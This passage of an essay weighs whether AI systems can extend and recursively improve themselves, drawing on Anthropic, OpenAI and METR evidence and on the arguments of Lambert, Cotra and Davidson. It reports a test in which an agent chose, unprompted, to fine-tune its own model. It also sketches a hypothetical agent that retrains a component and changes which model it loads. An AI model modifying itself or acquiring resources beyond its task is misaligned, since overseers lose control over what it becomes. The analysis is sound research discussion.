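3. Only trainers outside the network can change its weights.
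4. Therefore, a system built on such networks cannot extend itself.

The width of a network's layers and its list of possible outputs stay the same after training. But a frozen model can take in new types of data as text or through a small trained connection, and a model that outputs only text can write a program that draws a picture.

Fixed weights also determine a single function from input to output. But the input can include instructions, worked examples and notes, so the network can do tasks that were not part of its training.

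A forward pass never changes a network's weights, so something outside the network has to change them. An ordinary program can do this, and a model that can write and run code can start one. In Irregular's test, an agent decided to fine-tune the model it was running on, though nobody had mentioned training.

### From one network to a whole system

Even if all three premises were true of every single network, the conclusion would not follow, because it is about a system. Suppose a company lets an agent run code, rent graphics processors and choose which model its own software loads. The company asks the agent to identify birds from recordings, which its model can't process. The agent could proceed like this:

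1. It downloads labelled recordings and sets some aside for a test.
2. It writes a script that trains an audio encoder and a projector to connect the encoder to its model, then runs the script on a rented processor.
3. It tests the new version on the recordings it set aside.
4. If the new version does well, the agent changes its settings so that the next session loads it.

The old network's formats, weights and abilities are unchanged, and a separate program did all the training, but the system can now identify birds because it replaced one of its parts. Similarly, programmers use a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, to build the compiler's next version. Agents already do most of the work needed for such a replacement when they train other models.

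A defender of the argument can correctly reply that this is still retraining, in the sense of a process that changes weights. But the conclusion still doesn't follow, because it also depends on the assumption that people have to carry out that process. The example counts as a system "extending itself" if that means gaining abilities without people doing the work, but not if it means gaining abilities without training any part of the system.

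Whether the agent has extended itself or built a successor also depends on whether "system" means one particular set of weights or includes the model's tools, memory and computers. Under the broader definition, the agent has extended itself.

A useful test for self-extension is whether the system would keep gaining abilities if people left the machines running but stopped working on it. People would still have made the processors, recorded the birds and paid the bill. But a standard that rules out all such help would also mean that a student who learns from library books isn't teaching herself.

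### Lasting gains and accelerating gains

The bird example shows only that self-extension is possible in principle. The claims that it is already happening with human help, and that it could accelerate without that help, each need their own evidence.

Suppose a system improves itself in rounds. If each round makes it 10% better on some measure, its score after ten rounds is 2.6 times its starting score. If each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the score levels off about 21% above its starting point, even though every gain lasts. Progress accelerates if later rounds bring larger gains or take less time.

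The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, September 2026) applies a similar distinction to the research. Recursive self-improvement means that a system's gains make it better at producing further gains. According to the survey, existing studies show that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but the studies don't establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. The main constraints it identifies are the quality of feedback, the way updates affect one another, and the need for independent tests.

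### Feedback, compute, data and access to weights

A self-extending system needs a way to measure whether a change helped. Suppose a model gets half the answers right on a 100-question test. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 5 points. If the system tries 20 useless changes and keeps the one with the best score, that change will appear to have gained about 9 points. Detecting a real gain of one point with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 questions. Testing the chosen change on new questions exposes a false gain, but someone or something has to supply those questions and check the answers. Both tasks are much easier in mathematics and programming than in subjects where experts disagree.

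Processing power limits large changes more than small ones. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 15 weeks. An agent can train an adapter on a single chip in hours, but it can't train a successor the size of Llama 3.1 405B unless someone gives it a data centre or it can pay for one.

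Some data also takes time to collect. A system can generate mathematics problems as fast as its computers allow, but data from a new sensor has to be recorded in the world, and data on a drug's effects over ten years takes ten years to collect.

An agent also needs access to the weights it is supposed to change. If its model runs on a company's servers and it can only send prompts, the agent can't edit the weights. It could switch to an open-weight model and train that, or the company could give it access. Access depends on what people allow, and a company that uses agents to develop its own models has reasons to grant it.

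### Lambert's case for diminishing returns

Nathan Lambert accepts that models are already helping to improve themselves, but argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that this won't lead to runaway progress. Runaway progress would require models to keep producing better models, each improvement to make the next one larger, and the process to lose no efficiency. Lambert expects friction to break these conditions and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

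One source of friction is that agents can automate only narrow kinds of research. An agent can lower a single measured error, but a good general model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the training stages after pretraining, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. For example, the model that GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the developer's version at calling software functions but was much worse at answering varied requests.

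Adding more agents also helps less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

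1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 3.6 times faster. Even if they did that 80% instantly, the job would go only five times faster, because people would still need as long as before for the other 20%.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a bottleneck of this kind, in which the company's models wrote code faster than people could review it. But the share of work left to people can shrink. For example, Claude now also reviews proposed changes to the company's code. If agents did 95% of the work instead of 80%, the maximum speed-up would rise from fivefold to twentyfold.

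Lambert also argues that companies are unlikely to let models run experiments costing billions of dollars without supervision. Early uses of AI in research cost less than a million dollars a day. Finally, Lambert cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen's evidence includes the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI research because the number of patents also depends on law and business practice.

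All these points concern the speed of improvement. If Lambert is right, self-extending systems could still be possible, but they would improve gradually and with human involvement.

### Why neural networks seemed unsuited to self-improvement

An older objection compares neural networks with the AI that people once expected to improve itself. As Lambert recounts, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, defined a "seed AI" in 2007 as one designed to understand and modify itself. It would read its own source code and rewrite the weak parts. The improved version would then do the same, perhaps within hours.

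A trained network has no comparable code for its abilities. Gradient training produced the weights, many abilities share the same weights, and checking that an edit hasn't damaged anything could be about as hard as understanding the whole network. The system could train a successor instead, but each attempt would take a lot of time and money. On this view, rapid self-improvement is implausible for neural networks.

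The experiments with edited weights weaken the point about understanding only slightly, because the clear successes involved narrow skills with exact rules. A better answer is that networks do have source code, namely the programs that define the architecture, prepare the data and run the training. The weights are more like the compiled program, and a language model can read and rewrite the source code without understanding them. The objection about cost still applies, and it makes an improvement cycle of hours much less likely for a large model than for a small one.

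### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

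In an analysis of the eightfold figure, Kwa points out that faster coding can raise code output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers once spent half their time coding and every result still needed the same mix of code and other work, instant coding would at most double code output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that AI also sped up other work, or that researchers now write a lot of code they would not have bothered to write before.

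Anthropic also tested whether Claude agents could carry out a whole research project on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

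Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models to suggest a better next step. A separate model, given the outcome of each session, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models can often suggest a way to avoid a mistake, but these results don't show that they choose better than researchers overall.

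OpenAI's figures also suggest people remain important. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's estimate that agents do three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers.

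*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

In a video for investors, transcribed by Willison (2026), an Anthropic co-founder says that bringing a new type of chip into use once took dozens of engineers several months, whereas Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. The company had an interest in impressing investors, but this is the kind of task that suits current models, because it has a clear test of success.

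Independent tests show a similar pattern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's original results showed the time horizons of leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The updated version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

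Models are still worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This supports Lambert's point about narrow goals, because designing a useful evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring.

The time horizons may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from the companies' own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Tasks inside a company are messier than benchmark tasks, so the internal figures are probably a better guide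 to how much work people can hand over to models today.

### Whether progress accelerates

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR's main estimate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI doing research, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

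Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

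Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. The reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If better methods normally account for half of the progress and the growth in computing power stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If they account for two thirds, the factor is 2.5.
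2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the current boost is tenfold.

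Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold. This agrees with Cotra's estimate but is only modest support for it, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and weighting computing power differently would change the estimate considerably. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Observers disagree mainly about whether AI's contribution to AI research compounds. Toner, Beers and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, report that some observers of AI research expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others consider AI research tools a mundane extension of existing software. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the question into three steps of a feedback loop. Better models have to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to increase research output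 even if computing power for experiments is limited, and the extra output has to produce better models.

Davidson considers the link from better models to labour much stronger than before METR's report. The link from labour to research output is less certain. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that computing power was already a strict bottleneck, but computing power could still become one later. Better methods may also depend on ever larger training runs, in which case they would come more slowly if companies couldn't keep building bigger data centres. Davidson regards the evidence for a self-accelerating loop as real but not overwhelming. Even without such a loop, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

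METR's finding is also about a company whose researchers still choose the problems and judge the results. It is evidence that AI can speed up improvement with human help, but it does not show how fast the same models would improve without those researchers.
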